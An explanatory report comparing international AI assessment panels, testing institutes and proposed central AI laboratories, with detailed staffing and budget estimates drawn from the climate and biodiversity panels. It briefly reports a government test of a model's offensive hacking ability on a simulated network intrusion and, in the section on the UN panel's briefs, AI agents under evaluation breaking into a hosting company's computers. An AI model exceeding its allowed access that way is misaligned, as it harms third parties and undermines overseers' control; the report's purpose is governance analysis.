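# International AI Assessment Panels and Central AI Laboratories: Staff, Money, Computing Power and Coordination

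## What is an assessment panel, and how does it differ from a central laboratory?

An assessment panel is a group of experts who review existing research and summarise it for governments. Its members do not run experiments. A central laboratory is a jointly funded organisation with its own researchers and equipment at one or a few sites. Its staff produce new research or AI systems. A testing institute falls between the two. It is a public body whose staff run experiments on AI models to measure what they can do and how they fail.

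Governments want assessment panels and central laboratories because the companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) hold most of the knowledge about it. The United Nations appointed an AI assessment panel in February 2026, and Britain runs a testing institute, the AI Security Institute. Proposals for a shared public laboratory are usually called "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva.

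### One question, three jobs

Suppose a government wants to know whether a new AI model can help someone attack computer networks. The question became urgent in April 2026, when the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company gave it only to selected organisations.

An assessment panel answers questions by reviewing results that other people have produced. For the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), 40 experts gathered such results. One AI model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let a remote attacker crash a machine with two malformed packets of data. Developers of the Firefox browser had fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. On a test that asks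 an AI system to reproduce 1,507 known vulnerabilities, the best success rate had risen from 22.6% to 83.1% in a year. The panel judged from these results that the same skill serves attackers and defenders, and that a few companies decide who gets it. It did not go beyond that judgement because its members set no rules and enforce no standards, according to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel.

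A testing institute answers questions about what a model can do by testing the model itself. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), from the AI Security Institute, describes two kinds of trial. In the simpler kind, a model must break into a small target system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, none of which any model had completed before April 2025. The harder trial was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which staff estimated would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model averaged 16.

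The simulated network had no defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so the AI Security Institute would not say whether Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended system. The figures were also out of date within weeks, when the institute tested a newer version of the model. That version finished the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts and completed a second simulation that the earlier version had failed.

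A laboratory would ask why the model has this ability and whether it can be removed or restricted to defenders. Its researchers might train several copies of a model on different data, compare how well each one attacks a network, and examine their internal workings for the cause. If they succeeded, they would produce a method for building safer models. Neither reading existing research nor testing a model can produce such a method, although testers often do some research to improve their tests.

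A panel depends on the other two jobs because it can review only what somebody has already found and published. The United Nations panel acknowledged this weakness, noting that government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share.

### Why computing power costs so much

In practice, a model is a very large set of numbers called weights, and training sets their values. A computer takes a stretch of text, uses the current weights to predict what comes next, compares its prediction with the real text, and slightly adjusts the weights to reduce the error. It repeats this across an enormous collection of writing, code and images. Further rounds of training reward the model for completing tasks.

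Every nudge takes arithmetic, and researchers measure the total in floating-point operations, which are single additions or multiplications. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model counts as a systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025, *International Agreements on AI Safety*). A chip that performs a million billion operations every second would need more than 300 years to do that many. Ten thousand such chips, running together without a pause, would need about 12 days, or nearly four months for a model that takes ten times as many operations.

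Producing one answer with a finished model takes far less arithmetic than training it. The computer passes the user's text through the weights to produce one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. But the amount of computing grows when a model works on a long task by itself. The AI Security Institute allowed up to 100 million tokens for each attempt at its simulated attack, so ten attempts could use a billion. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit, so a test with a lower limit would have made it look less dangerous.

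Few firms can supply the machines needed for AI computing. The United Nations panel lists three steps in the supply chain where a single company holds at least 80% of the world market: ASML for the most advanced chip-printing equipment, TSMC for making leading-edge chips, and NVIDIA for designing AI chips. Companies with that much of the market can charge high prices. Ownership of the finished machines is also concentrated. In 2025 the United States held 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China held 15%. A public laboratory that wants to train a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) has to buy machines in this market or borrow them from someone who already has them.

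### The four resources

Staff, money, compute with model access, and coordination are the four things every design needs in some amount.

Staff means everyone who works for a panel or laboratory, whether or not it pays them. That covers the scientists who write a panel's chapters, the engineers who keep a laboratory's computers running, and the secretariat (the paid employees who organise a panel's meetings, drafting, travel and publication). Money means the cash a panel or laboratory receives and spends.

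Compute is the computing power used to train, run or test models. Model access is permission, and the technical means, to examine a model. Each is of limited use without the other. Researchers who have plenty of chips but no access can study only models that they build themselves or that a developer has released for download, while those who have access but no chips cannot run long trials. Access also varies in degree. Scholefield and colleagues describe the most limited kind as black-box access, where an examiner types in requests and reads the replies like any user. With the fullest kind, called white-box access, the examiner can inspect the weights, watch the model's internal calculations as it works, and retrain it. A panel that only reads existing research needs neither chips nor access, which is the main reason it costs little.

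Coordination cost is the time and money people spend on working together rather than on the work itself. For a panel, it includes meetings across time zones and arguments over wording. For a laboratory, it includes bargaining among member states over who pays and where the building goes, and contracts in which companies agree to open their models.

### Budgeted cost and full cost

A panel's published budget leaves out much of what the panel uses, and the largest omission is usually expert time. The 234 scientists who wrote the 2021 assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) worked for free, according to Gulf News' *234 scientists spent years working on United Nations report for free*, and they reviewed more than 14,000 studies. Membership of the UN's AI panel is also a "non-remunerated position", according to the United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates*. If each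 of its 40 members gave one day a week, the panel would receive the equivalent of eight full-time experts' work, and none of it would appear in the accounts as salary.

The other omission is in-kind contributions, which are staff, equipment, computing time or premises that a donor gives instead of money. The IPCC's budget paper of October 2025 lists several resources outside the budget, including two senior secretariat posts provided by its UN parent agencies and technical support units that twelve governments help maintain. The equivalent panel for biodiversity, IPBES (2021), valued its in-kind contributions, which did not pass through its trust fund, at $1.8 million in 2019 and $1.6 million in 2020. IPBES budgets $150,000 a year for a typical support unit, enough for one professional, a part-time assistant and travel. It expects an outside contribution of about the same size, so the budget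 line shows only about half the unit's cost.

The full cost of a body is its cash spending plus these gifts and the unpaid time. Pricing the time is partly guesswork, since a scientist who reads 200 papers for a panel might have read some of them anyway. But comparing budgets makes a panel look cheaper than it is, because a laboratory's budget includes its researchers' pay, while a panel's budget omits the value of its scientists' unpaid time.

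Even after that correction, the panel will almost certainly cost less, but that would be a good reason to choose it only if the two bodies did the same job. If a government needs a way to stop models from attacking networks and nobody has invented one, a panel's review of the literature won't help. A laboratory would be just as little use to a government whose real difficulty is that 100 other governments don't accept the evidence.

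### How researchers have classified the proposals

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) was an early paper to draw this division by function. Its eleven authors came from universities and AI companies, including Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and one of them, Yoshua Bengio, now co-chairs the UN panel. The paper describes four possible institutions. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards and perhaps check compliance. A Frontier AI Collaborative would spread access to the technology. The Commission on Frontier AI corresponds to the assessment panel, and the AI Safety Project corresponds to the central laboratory.

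The Commission would bring experts together to establish a scientific position on the opportunities and risks of advanced AI. It is modelled on the climate and biodiversity panels and the panel that assesses damage to the ozone layer. Ho and colleagues noted that there was little research on the risks of advanced AI for a commission to assess, and warned that governments might bend the findings to suit their interests. Broad membership helps with legitimacy but can make agreement harder. Ho and colleagues doubted that a large, politically representative commission could keep up, and suggested that lighter advisory panels might serve better.

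The AI Safety Project would recruit leading researchers to make AI systems more reliable and harder to misuse. It would give them large computers, engineers and, through agreements with developers, access to advanced models. Its precedents are CERN and ITER, the international fusion experiment. One objection is that the project could draw safety researchers away from the companies building the riskiest systems, though joint appointments might reduce this loss. Model access is a harder problem. Companies have good reason to refuse it, because a visiting researcher could copy a model's weights or learn enough to rebuild it.

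Ho and colleagues had a partial answer. Researchers can develop many tests through ordinary outside access. Work on a model's internal mechanism requires the weights, but may not require the latest model. Using an older model would protect secrets and save money, since they also cite estimates that the computing cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. The argument fails for dangers that appear only in the newest systems, such as the jump in hacking skill in 2026.

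The classification has no separate category for testing institutes. Ho and colleagues put model auditing under the Governance Organization and evaluation research under the Safety Project. They thought one body could combine several roles, though, and called the Commission and the Safety Project an obvious pair. A commission could add research staff, or a laboratory could start publishing assessments.

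*International AI Institutions*, a literature review by Maas and Villalobos (2023) for the Institute for Law & AI, sorts 49 proposals for new AI institutions into seven models.

| Model | What the body does | Existing example | Proposal for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus-building | Establishes shared knowledge | IPCC | Commission on Frontier AI |
| Political consensus-building and norm-setting | Helps states agree on a response | G7 | International AI Organisation, as a discussion forum |
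| Coordination of policy and regulation | Aligns national rules | International Civil Aviation Organization | Advanced AI Governance Organization |
| Enforcement of standards or restrictions | Inspects and restricts | International Atomic Energy Agency | International AI Safety Agency |
| Stabilisation and emergency response | Warns of crises and manages them | Financial Stability Board | Geotechnology Stability Board |
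| International joint research | Runs shared research | CERN | CERN for AI; AI Safety Project |
| Distribution of benefits and access | Spreads a technology | Gavi, the vaccine alliance | Frontier AI Collaborative |

The review also traces the origins of the popular comparisons to the IPCC and CERN. In 2018 France and Canada planned an intergovernmental panel on AI like the IPCC, but the plan turned into a different body, the Global Partnership on AI. The phrase "CERN for AI" is associated with Philipp Slusallek of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, who wanted an open collaboration in which data and knowledge would be shared freely. LAION, a network that promotes open AI research, later asked for a public computing facility with at least 100,000 advanced AI chips. Charlotte Stix proposed a headquarters with affiliated laboratories that would do most of the research. This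 is closer to a distributed institute, whose researchers and equipment stay at many existing institutions.

Both comparisons have critics. Maas and Villalobos report the objection that almost two decades of international climate assessments came before the IPCC, while AI had no such groundwork. Climate scientists also had rich data, whereas companies restrict much of the data on digital technology. Sceptics of a grand safety laboratory argued that a crash programme needs a single goal, and that researchers disagree about what making AI safe means. Proposals for joint research had drawn few sustained critiques by 2023, perhaps because they contained so little detail to criticise. The reviewers found that across all seven models, "most of the time proposals are vague" about the features an institution would need. A government estimating what any of these institutions would cost had to start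 from the older organisations they imitate.

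## What did the climate and biodiversity panels need in people, money and time?

The IPCC has about 15 secretariat staff and several hundred unpaid authors, and it spends roughly 7 to 10 million Swiss francs (CHF) in cash a year. A franc is worth somewhat more than a US dollar. Each assessment takes five to eight years. The biodiversity platform, IPBES, works in much the same way on a smaller scale, and its authors are also unpaid.

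### One assessment, from outline to approval

The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) founded the IPCC in 1988. *Understanding Lessons from the IPCC to Inform the AMR Panel* (Hughes, Beynon and McDonnell, 2025), written for people designing a similar panel on antimicrobial resistance (AMR), divides the IPCC into five parts: the panel, the bureau, the authors, the technical support units and the secretariat in Geneva. The panel consists of 195 member governments, which meet in plenary twice a year and elect the bureau, a group of scientists who lead each assessment. Small technical support units organise the authors, who write the reports. Three working groups each produce a volume, one on the physical science, one on the effects of climate change and one on ways to limit it.

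The seventh assessment, now under way, began like all the others with scoping, in which experts draft an outline of each volume for governments to approve. Governments approved the outlines in Hangzhou, China, in February 2025. Governments, observer organisations and the bureau then nominated authors, and the leaders of each working group chose among the nominees, considering region, gender and experience as well as expertise. They had made their choice by August 2025, according to *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026). The panel has no shortage of volunteers, and one methodology report on carbon removal attracted 559 nominees in about a month, according to the secretariat's progress report to the IPCC (2026).

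Authors write several drafts and usually meet four times. The IPCC paid for 251 people to travel to the first meeting, in Paris in December 2025. Between meetings, outside experts and governments review the drafts. Reviewing the drafts is a large job even for a report on a single subject. The first draft of a special report on cities drew more than 30,000 comments in eight weeks, from a pool of over 4,500 registered reviewers. A draft on short-lived pollutants drew about 6,300.

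At the end, governments go through each volume's summary for policymakers line by line, in a session of about five days. They still disagree about when to hold these sessions. Bomzan reported that the options under discussion in October 2026 put the first volume in April or May 2028 and the last between September 2028 and July 2029. Even on the fastest option, the authors chosen in August 2025 will have worked for two years and eight months before the first volume appears.

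### Who pays for what

The IPCC's cash comes from a trust fund to which governments contribute voluntarily. The secretariat proposed a budget of CHF 12.1 million for 2026, but actual spending tends to be lower than budgeted. The 2025 budget was CHF 10.4 million, while spending that year was CHF 6.9 million, according to a fundraising paper (IPCC, 2026). One reason is that fewer people travel than the budget allows for. The secretariat budgeted for 120 funded journeys to the October 2025 plenary in Lima, but 78 people received support. Allowing for such savings, the IPCC expected to spend CHF 8.8 million in 2026 and CHF 9.8 million in 2027.

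The IPCC budgets more for travel than for staff. Its 2026 budget sets aside about CHF 5.5 million, or 45% of the total, for the travel of delegates and experts from developing countries and economies in transition (mostly former communist states). That covers nearly 1,400 trips at the standard rate of CHF 4,000 each. The secretariat costs CHF 3.2 million, about a quarter of the budget. Much of the rest of the IPCC's work is paid for outside this budget.

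| Who pays | What they pay for | Amount, where known |
|---|---|---|
| Trust fund | Most secretariat staff, meetings, travel from poorer countries, translation | CHF 6.9 million spent in 2025 |
| WMO and UNEP | The Secretary (WMO), the Deputy Secretary (UNEP) and the Geneva offices (WMO) | Outside the budget |
| Governments that host support units | Staff and premises for the units | About CHF 1 million a year for Japan's unit |
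| Countries that host meetings | Meeting rooms and local services | Outside the budget |
| Richer member countries | Travel for their own delegates and authors | Outside the budget |
| Universities, government laboratories and other employers | Authors' salaries | CHF 12–42 million per assessment, as estimated below |

The support units together probably employ more people than the secretariat. Hughes and colleagues put the staff of each unit at 5 to 10, so the four units, three for the working groups and one for the task force on greenhouse gas inventories, would have 20 to 40 in total. Japan pays for the inventory unit and sent CHF 990,930 for it in 2024. If the other three cost about the same, the four would add about CHF 4 million a year, more than half of what the trust fund spent in 2025.

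The IPCC relies on donated services and money, and neither is guaranteed. WMO used to provide some administrative services for free, but in the 2026 budget it moved part of their cost to the trust fund, which added CHF 300,000 to the secretariat's bill. Donors gave the IPCC about CHF 208 million between 1989 and June 2025, and more than a quarter of it came from the United States. The trust fund has lost roughly 30% of its value in recent years, partly because American money stopped, according to Inside Climate News' *Global Climate Panel Faces Strife, Potential Funding Crunch*. Donations totalled CHF 3.8 million in 2025, a little over half of that year's spending. By the middle of 2026, the IPCC had received only 19% of that year's budget, an official told governments, according to PINA, a Pacific news service.

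The IPCC had CHF 14.7 million in reserve at the start of 2026. If donations stay at their 2025 level and spending follows the plan, it expects the reserve to run out by the end of 2028, possibly before the last volume is finished. The secretariat also may not spend this money until governments approve a budget, and they nearly missed the deadline for the 2027 budget. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) describes the partial budget they agreed on in December 2026, which the IPCC's chair called a "severe compromise".

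Unlike panels that rely on voluntary funding, the UN's scientific committee on radiation, founded in 1955, draws on the UN's regular budget, to which all member states must contribute. Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation*, credit this arrangement with helping the committee keep its authority for nearly seventy years. But the committee is smaller than the climate and biodiversity panels, with only 31 member states, and it studies only one hazard.

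### What the unpaid work is worth

The climate panel's 2021 report, written by 234 scientists, is only the physical science volume of a three-volume assessment. If the other two volumes need teams of about the same size, a full assessment has roughly 700 authors.

Their hours are harder to estimate. Inside Climate News reported that they "volunteer hundreds of hours". A low estimate might be 300 hours each over the whole assessment, and a high one might be a day a week for three years, or about 1,000 hours. At 1,700 hours per working year, the total is between about 124 and 420 years of full-time work. The secretariat's 15 staff put in 45 years of work over three years, so the authors contribute roughly three to nine times as much labour.

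Assuming a year of a scientist's time costs CHF 100,000, including the employer's costs, the authors' work is worth between CHF 12 million and CHF 42 million. The IPCC expected to spend about CHF 26 million in cash from 2026 to 2028, so the donated time is worth between about half and one and a half times the cash spending. This probably understates the share contributed by donated time, because the cash also pays for special reports and methodology reports, whose authors are not among the 700.

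The estimate also leaves out the reviewers and the contributing authors, whom chapter teams bring in to supply a figure or a few paragraphs. If each of the 30,000 comments on the cities report took 15 minutes, the reviewers spent 7,500 hours on a single draft, which is more than four years of full-time work for one person.

A new panel could not count on experts doing this work unpaid. Most IPCC authors work at universities or in government agencies and laboratories, where employers can treat IPCC work as part of the job. Experts who work at private companies or depend on successive grants may find it much harder to spare a day a week.

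### The biodiversity platform and a panel without governments

The Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES), founded in 2012, copied much of this design. A standing panel of 25 experts oversees the science, and larger teams form for each assessment. Velasco and colleagues note that its trust fund needs constant fundraising, and that having to reconcile journal articles with the knowledge of Indigenous and local communities makes its assessments more complex.

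The IPBES global assessment of 2019 had 145 authors, a fifth as many as the IPCC. They worked on it for about three years. If each gave a day a week, they donated 87 years of full-time work, worth about $8.7 million at $100,000 a year. By comparison, the in-kind contributions that IPBES recorded for 2019 and 2020 totaled $3.4 million.

Scholars can also set up a panel without governments. The International Panel on Social Progress (IPSP), which studies social and economic questions, seeks money from universities, foundations, international organisations and philanthropists so that no single funder can interfere. IPSP's *Partnership and funding* sets out a plan for 2024 to 2027 in which the panel's needs grow from €1.5 million to €2.5 million "at the end of the period". These figures are fundraising targets, and the plan does not state whether they are yearly amounts. They are most likely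 annual budgets that rise over the four years, totalling about €8 million. If the larger figure is a running total, the panel needs only €2.5 million for all four years.

On the more likely reading, the IPSP would need roughly a quarter to a third of the IPCC's annual spending. It saves money by not holding plenary sessions for 195 governments, but it also has no officials whose job requires them to read its drafts.

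### Which costs buy attention from governments?

Hughes and colleagues found that governments make more use of a report when their own officials helped produce it. An official who has to comment on a draft must read it, ask other ministries about it and work out what it means for the country. By the time the report comes out, the government has people who understand it and feel that it is partly theirs. This matters most to countries that cannot afford a national assessment and rely on the IPCC's.

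This requires plenary sessions and government reviews. A five-day approval session costs the trust fund CHF 830,000, of which CHF 480,000 is travel. The outline budget for 2028 includes three sessions, one for each volume, for a total of CHF 2.5 million, or a quarter of the year's budget. Governments pay separately for their officials' time.

Some people interviewed for the study doubted that the approval sessions are worth having. They thought governments would feel enough ownership if they approved the outline and reviewed the drafts, and that scientists could then have the last word. If they are right, a new panel could drop its most expensive meetings and lose little, but the evidence isn't strong enough to settle the question. The study drew on roundtables and interviews with 14 people who had worked in the IPCC or researched it, and on Hughes's own fieldwork since 2008. They know the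 process well, but they have never seen the IPCC work without line-by-line approval.

A report's influence also depends on who receives it in each government. Each country has a focal point, an official who passes documents between the IPCC and the national ministries. Some focal points organise seminars across government when a report appears. Others have no staff to help them, or work in a weather office with little influence over energy or finance. The IPCC's budget does not pay for their work, so a panel can spend heavily on a report and still depend on one overworked official to get it read.

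### Which costs bring in poorer countries?

Travel funding helps delegates attend plenaries but does not guarantee them much say in the decisions. About 120 governments attend a typical plenary, according to Hughes and colleagues, but only around 40 take an active part in the decisions. Several large developing countries are among the most active, including Brazil, China, India and Saudi Arabia. Smaller delegations have fewer people to follow the text, and delegates whose travel is paid for by the trust fund sometimes have to leave before the end if a session overruns.

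The IPCC estimated that its work in 2027 would cost CHF 9.8 million with in-person meetings and CHF 3.1 million with every meeting online. The online plan saves on travel, but it also drops the editing, translation and printing of new reports.

The IPCC's online budget talks in December 2026 showed some of the drawbacks of meeting remotely. More than 30 African countries had written beforehand to warn of unreliable electricity and internet connections, awkward time zones and a lack of suitable rooms. A negotiator from Chad told Carbon Brief that fewer than 10 managed to take part. This is one delegate's count of one meeting, and there is no comparable count for an in-person session. Still, it suggests that a good part of the travel budget pays for participation that video calls cannot yet provide.

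Authors from poorer countries face different obstacles. Hughes and colleagues list a lack of time for the work, limited access to academic journals and poor connections for online chapter meetings. Researchers at less famous institutions may also have less influence with their co-authors. Less research is published on poorer regions, so authors covering them have to search for reports that never appeared in a journal. Chapter lead authors in rich countries often get research help from their governments or employers. The trust fund pays for plane tickets for authors from poorer countries, but its budget doesn't cover authors' salaries or research assistants.

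Support units can help with this. Two scientists lead each working group, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. In the past, nearly all the support staff worked at the richer country's institution, so the ideas and contacts of that country's scientist tended to dominate the report. The IPCC has tried to spread the help more evenly. In the seventh assessment, China, Singapore, Malaysia and Pakistan host units alongside richer partners. Malaysia's unit needed outside money, and the IPCC's revised budget for 2025 included CHF 904,508 for it from Australia, New Zealand, Norway, Sweden and the United States. That sum would pay for about 226 journeys to meetings.

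## How are the international AI assessment panels staffed and paid for?

Two international panels assess AI research for governments, and other organisations lend them much of their staff. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 unpaid members, 21 named support staff and four named donors. The International AI Safety Report, a separate project that grew out of a 2023 summit in Britain, has a chair, 33 writers and a secretariat of 14. Both reports list these people but not what the work cost, so anyone comparing the two has to estimate it from staff lists and meeting schedules.

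### What governments asked for, and what they gave

Governments created the UN panel by consensus in August 2025, in resolution 79/325. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, representing neither their governments nor their employers. Each year they must write one report that synthesises existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI, and they can add thematic briefs on single subjects. The panel may not cover military AI, and its reports must be relevant to policy without prescribing it.

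The panel presents its annual report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments, companies and other groups that lasts up to two days. It has two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, who also answer governments' questions in the General Assembly up to twice a year.

The resolution contains no budget for the panel. Governments asked the Secretary-General to support it "within existing resources and mandates", meaning with staff the UN already employed. For anything more, they encouraged states, companies, foundations and other donors to contribute money voluntarily, and specified that these gifts should be public. The UN's radiation committee, by contrast, receives a share of the regular UN budget.

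The panel may also have to seek donations while its own future is uncertain. The General Assembly can reconsider the panel's terms in the session that opens in September 2027, when the members will be only a little over halfway through their three years. A donor considering a long grant therefore can't be sure that the panel will still exist in its present form to spend it.

The resolution also sets out few procedures. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in the UN's AI negotiations, calls it vague in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Governments left out detailed principles for the panel because they could not agree on them. The climate and biodiversity panels each have a plenary of member states that decides how to prepare reports and handle conflicts of interest. The AI panel's members had to settle much of this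 among themselves while writing their first report.

### How 2,600 applicants became 40 members

The UN says it received more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries when it advertised for members from 25 September to 31 October 2025. Secretary-General António Guterres recommended 40 people, about one in 65 applicants, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026.

The list had to balance expertise, discipline, region and gender, and give "due consideration" to governments' nominees. UN employees were not eligible. No more than two members could share a nationality or an employer.

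The panel's 19 women and 21 men come from 37 countries. China, Germany and the United States have two members each, and the other 34 countries have one. According to the biographies in *Panel Members*, published by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, at least seven members work mainly for American universities or companies, although the panel has only two American members. The member from Senegal teaches at Princeton, the member from Iran at Carnegie Mellon, and the member from Saint Kitts and Nevis at Washington University in St. Louis. Egypt's member works in Switzerland and Nigeria's in Canada. Princeton and ETH Zurich, a Swiss university, each have two members on the panel, the most allowed from one institution.

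Other members, including those from Uganda, South Africa, Brazil and Chile, work in their home countries. But a Senegalese professor at Princeton has Princeton's library, students and internet connection. By choosing some members in this position, the panel has partly avoided the obstacles that climate authors in poorer countries face, without helping researchers in Dakar who lack those resources.

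### Writing a report in three months

The members first met on 3 March 2026, and their report was due on 1 July. They elected Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa as co-chairs. Bengio is a Canadian computer scientist, and Ressa is a journalist from the Philippines who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021. The co-chairs explained their working methods to governments on 19 June, in the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026).

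Seven working groups did most of the drafting. They covered the science of AI; its uses in fields such as health and farming; the economy; security and the environment; human rights and democracy; culture and child safety; and the management of AI. Members ranked the groups they wanted to join. In each group, a volunteer kept the work on schedule and circulated drafts but had no extra say over the text. Members could read the drafts and attend the meetings of any group, and the whole panel met online once a week.

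In April the members met for three days in Madrid, where they discussed the report's structure and scope. They also formed a smaller editorial group, with at least one volunteer from each working group, to make urgent decisions between the weekly meetings. The panel held more than 60 meetings online, but Madrid was the only one in person. Bengio told governments that the trip had been vital and asked them to pay for more such meetings. At the climate panel's standard rate of CHF 4,000 a journey, flying in 40 people would cost about CHF 160,000.

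The members also agreed that each of them would read the finished text and either approve it or not. The report would record any objection at the end, but no single member could stop publication. In the end, no member objected to the report. This procedure is far quicker than the climate panel's, in which governments approve the text line by line. But Ressa warned that when 40 people have to agree, they "build toward the center", and she called the evidence in the report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling".

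The report is 58 pages long and lists 386 references, whereas the 2021 climate volume reviewed more than 14,000 studies. A few papers are listed twice, a small sign of how quickly the report was put together. The panel called the report preliminary, and its next annual report is due in time for the Dialogue in New York in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page.

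The panel can work faster on a narrow subject. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was evaluating AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little human supervision) when they broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel published a brief on the incident on 21 September (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, 2026). The panel concluded that stopping this incident did not show that people can reliably control such agents.

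The panel released the brief as an "advance unedited version" so that it would be ready while world leaders were in New York. Oweke notes that thematic briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual report. Accepting less scrutiny for speed may be sensible when a technology changes within months, provided that readers know which kind of document they are reading.

### How much time did the members give?

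The UN has not said how many hours the members worked, but the meeting schedule allows a rough estimate. Bengio said most members had two or three meetings a week, and the panel describes the work as taking three months, or about 13 weeks. If a typical meeting lasted 90 minutes, a member with three a week spent about 59 hours in online meetings. If the three days in Madrid ran eight hours each, they add 24 hours, for a total of about 83.

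This estimate is probably too high. If all seven working groups had met every week, the panel would have held more than 90 group meetings, plus 13 weekly plenaries. The United Nations reports "over 60" online meetings in total, so the groups probably met less often, perhaps five times each. A member who attended those five meetings and every plenary would have spent 27 hours online, or 51 hours including Madrid.

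So each member spent between 50 and 80 hours on meetings. For all 40 members, that comes to between 1.2 and 1.9 years of full-time work, at 1,700 hours a year.

Members also read and wrote outside meetings. Ressa said that every member had spent much more time on the panel than expected. If each hour of meetings required another hour of preparation, the members gave between 2.4 and 3.9 years of work. At $100,000 a year, the rate used earlier for the biodiversity authors, their time was worth between $240,000 and $390,000. These estimates depend most on the assumed preparation time, which is a guess. A member who drafted several pages could easily have spent three hours writing for every hour in a meeting.

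### Who runs the secretariat?

The preliminary report names 21 people in the panel's secretariat. They work for seven different parts of the UN.

| Task | People | Employer |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership and coordination | 4 | Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies |
| Fundraising and logistics | 2 | Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies |
| Communications | 3 | Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies |
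| Editing and drafting | 3 | United Nations University |
| Rapporteurs, who normally record discussions | 9 | UNESCO (3), International Telecommunication Union (2), human rights office (2), Industrial Development Organization (1), Department of Peace Operations (1) |

In practice, "existing resources" largely meant borrowing staff and services from other offices. Twelve of the 21 people came from outside the coordinating office, and their own agencies presumably kept paying them. Three more UN departments helped with conference services, publicity and maps.

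The list does not show how much of their time these people gave. If they all worked full-time on the panel from its first meeting until the report came out, they supplied about seven years of work. If they averaged half their time, they supplied about 3.5 years. Assuming a UN employee costs $150,000 a year, the secretariat's work was worth between about $500,000 and $1 million.

On these figures, the support staff did at least about as much work as the members, and possibly nearly three times as much. At the climate panel, the members do more than the support staff. Part of the difference is that the climate panel's technical support units sit outside its secretariat. But the AI panel also had to produce a text quickly with 40 members who all had other jobs, and it could hardly have done so without people to take notes, edit drafts and chase replies.

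According to Oweke, member states hoped the secretariat would draw on a working group of many UN agencies, and did not want to hand it to the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which has its own role in AI policy. The agencies did lend people, but the digital office supplied nine of the 21 staff, including everyone who handled coordination, money and publicity.

The panel has some protection from its hosts. The three editors report to the panel on the content of the text and to the United Nations University on administrative matters. The UN cannot review or approve the findings.

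### Who pays?

The secretariat thanks the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, for money and in-kind contributions, and says the panel could not have done its work without them. The fund belongs to the philanthropic organisation of eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar. Spain had also led the negotiations over the resolution that created the panel, together with Costa Rica.

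The report gives no amounts and does not separate money from other help, so a reader cannot tell whether one donor paid for nearly everything or all four gave similar sums. Governments had asked for contributions to be "made public in the interest of full transparency", and a list of names meets that request only in a very limited way. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) criticised both omissions in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, a week after the report came out. It is unclear whether the UN has released the figures since.

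### The International AI Safety Report

The other panel began at the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where governments asked for shared evidence on advanced AI. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the second edition of its report, published in February 2026. Bengio chairs this panel too.

He oversees two lead writers, three chapter leads, four core writers and 24 other writers, most of them at universities and research institutes. None of the 33 lists a major AI developer as an employer. Twenty-four senior researchers, including the economist Daron Acemoglu and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, advise on the drafts. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated people to a separate advisory panel. Its published list includes China, India, the European Union and the UN, but not the United States. More than 100 experts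 contributed in total, including these advisers.

Drafts go through two rounds of review. Specialists outside the project read the early versions, and then the government nominees, the senior advisers, and representatives of companies and civil society read a combined draft. Eighteen companies took part in the second round, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The writers consider the comments but do not have to accept them. Governments have no vote on the text, and the chair is ultimately responsible for it.

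Of the 14 people in the secretariat, nine work at Britain's AI Security Institute and five at Mila, a research institute in Quebec that Bengio founded. Britain therefore provides staff as well as money. *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, an article in Tech Policy Press, mentions a "UK-funded State of AI Safety report", which is almost certainly this one. The British Crown also owns the report's copyright.

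The report's credits list people but no sums, so its cost can only be estimated roughly. Planning began in February 2025, a year before publication. If the 14 secretariat staff spent between half and all of that year on the report, they contributed 7 to 14 person-years. The nine main writers might have spent between half and all of their time on it from July 2025 onwards, and the other 24 writers about 100 hours each, which would add four to seven person-years. At £80,000 per person-year, this work would cost between about £0.9 million and £1.7 million, excluding travel, design and the time of advisers and reviewers. Even the higher figure is well below the CHF 6.9 million in cash that the climate panel's trust fund spent in 2025.

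| | UN panel | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | 40 members | Chair and 33 writers |
| What governments do | Appoint the members; question the co-chairs up to twice a year | Nominate advisers, who comment on a draft |
| Support staff named | 21, from seven UN bodies | 14, from two institutes |
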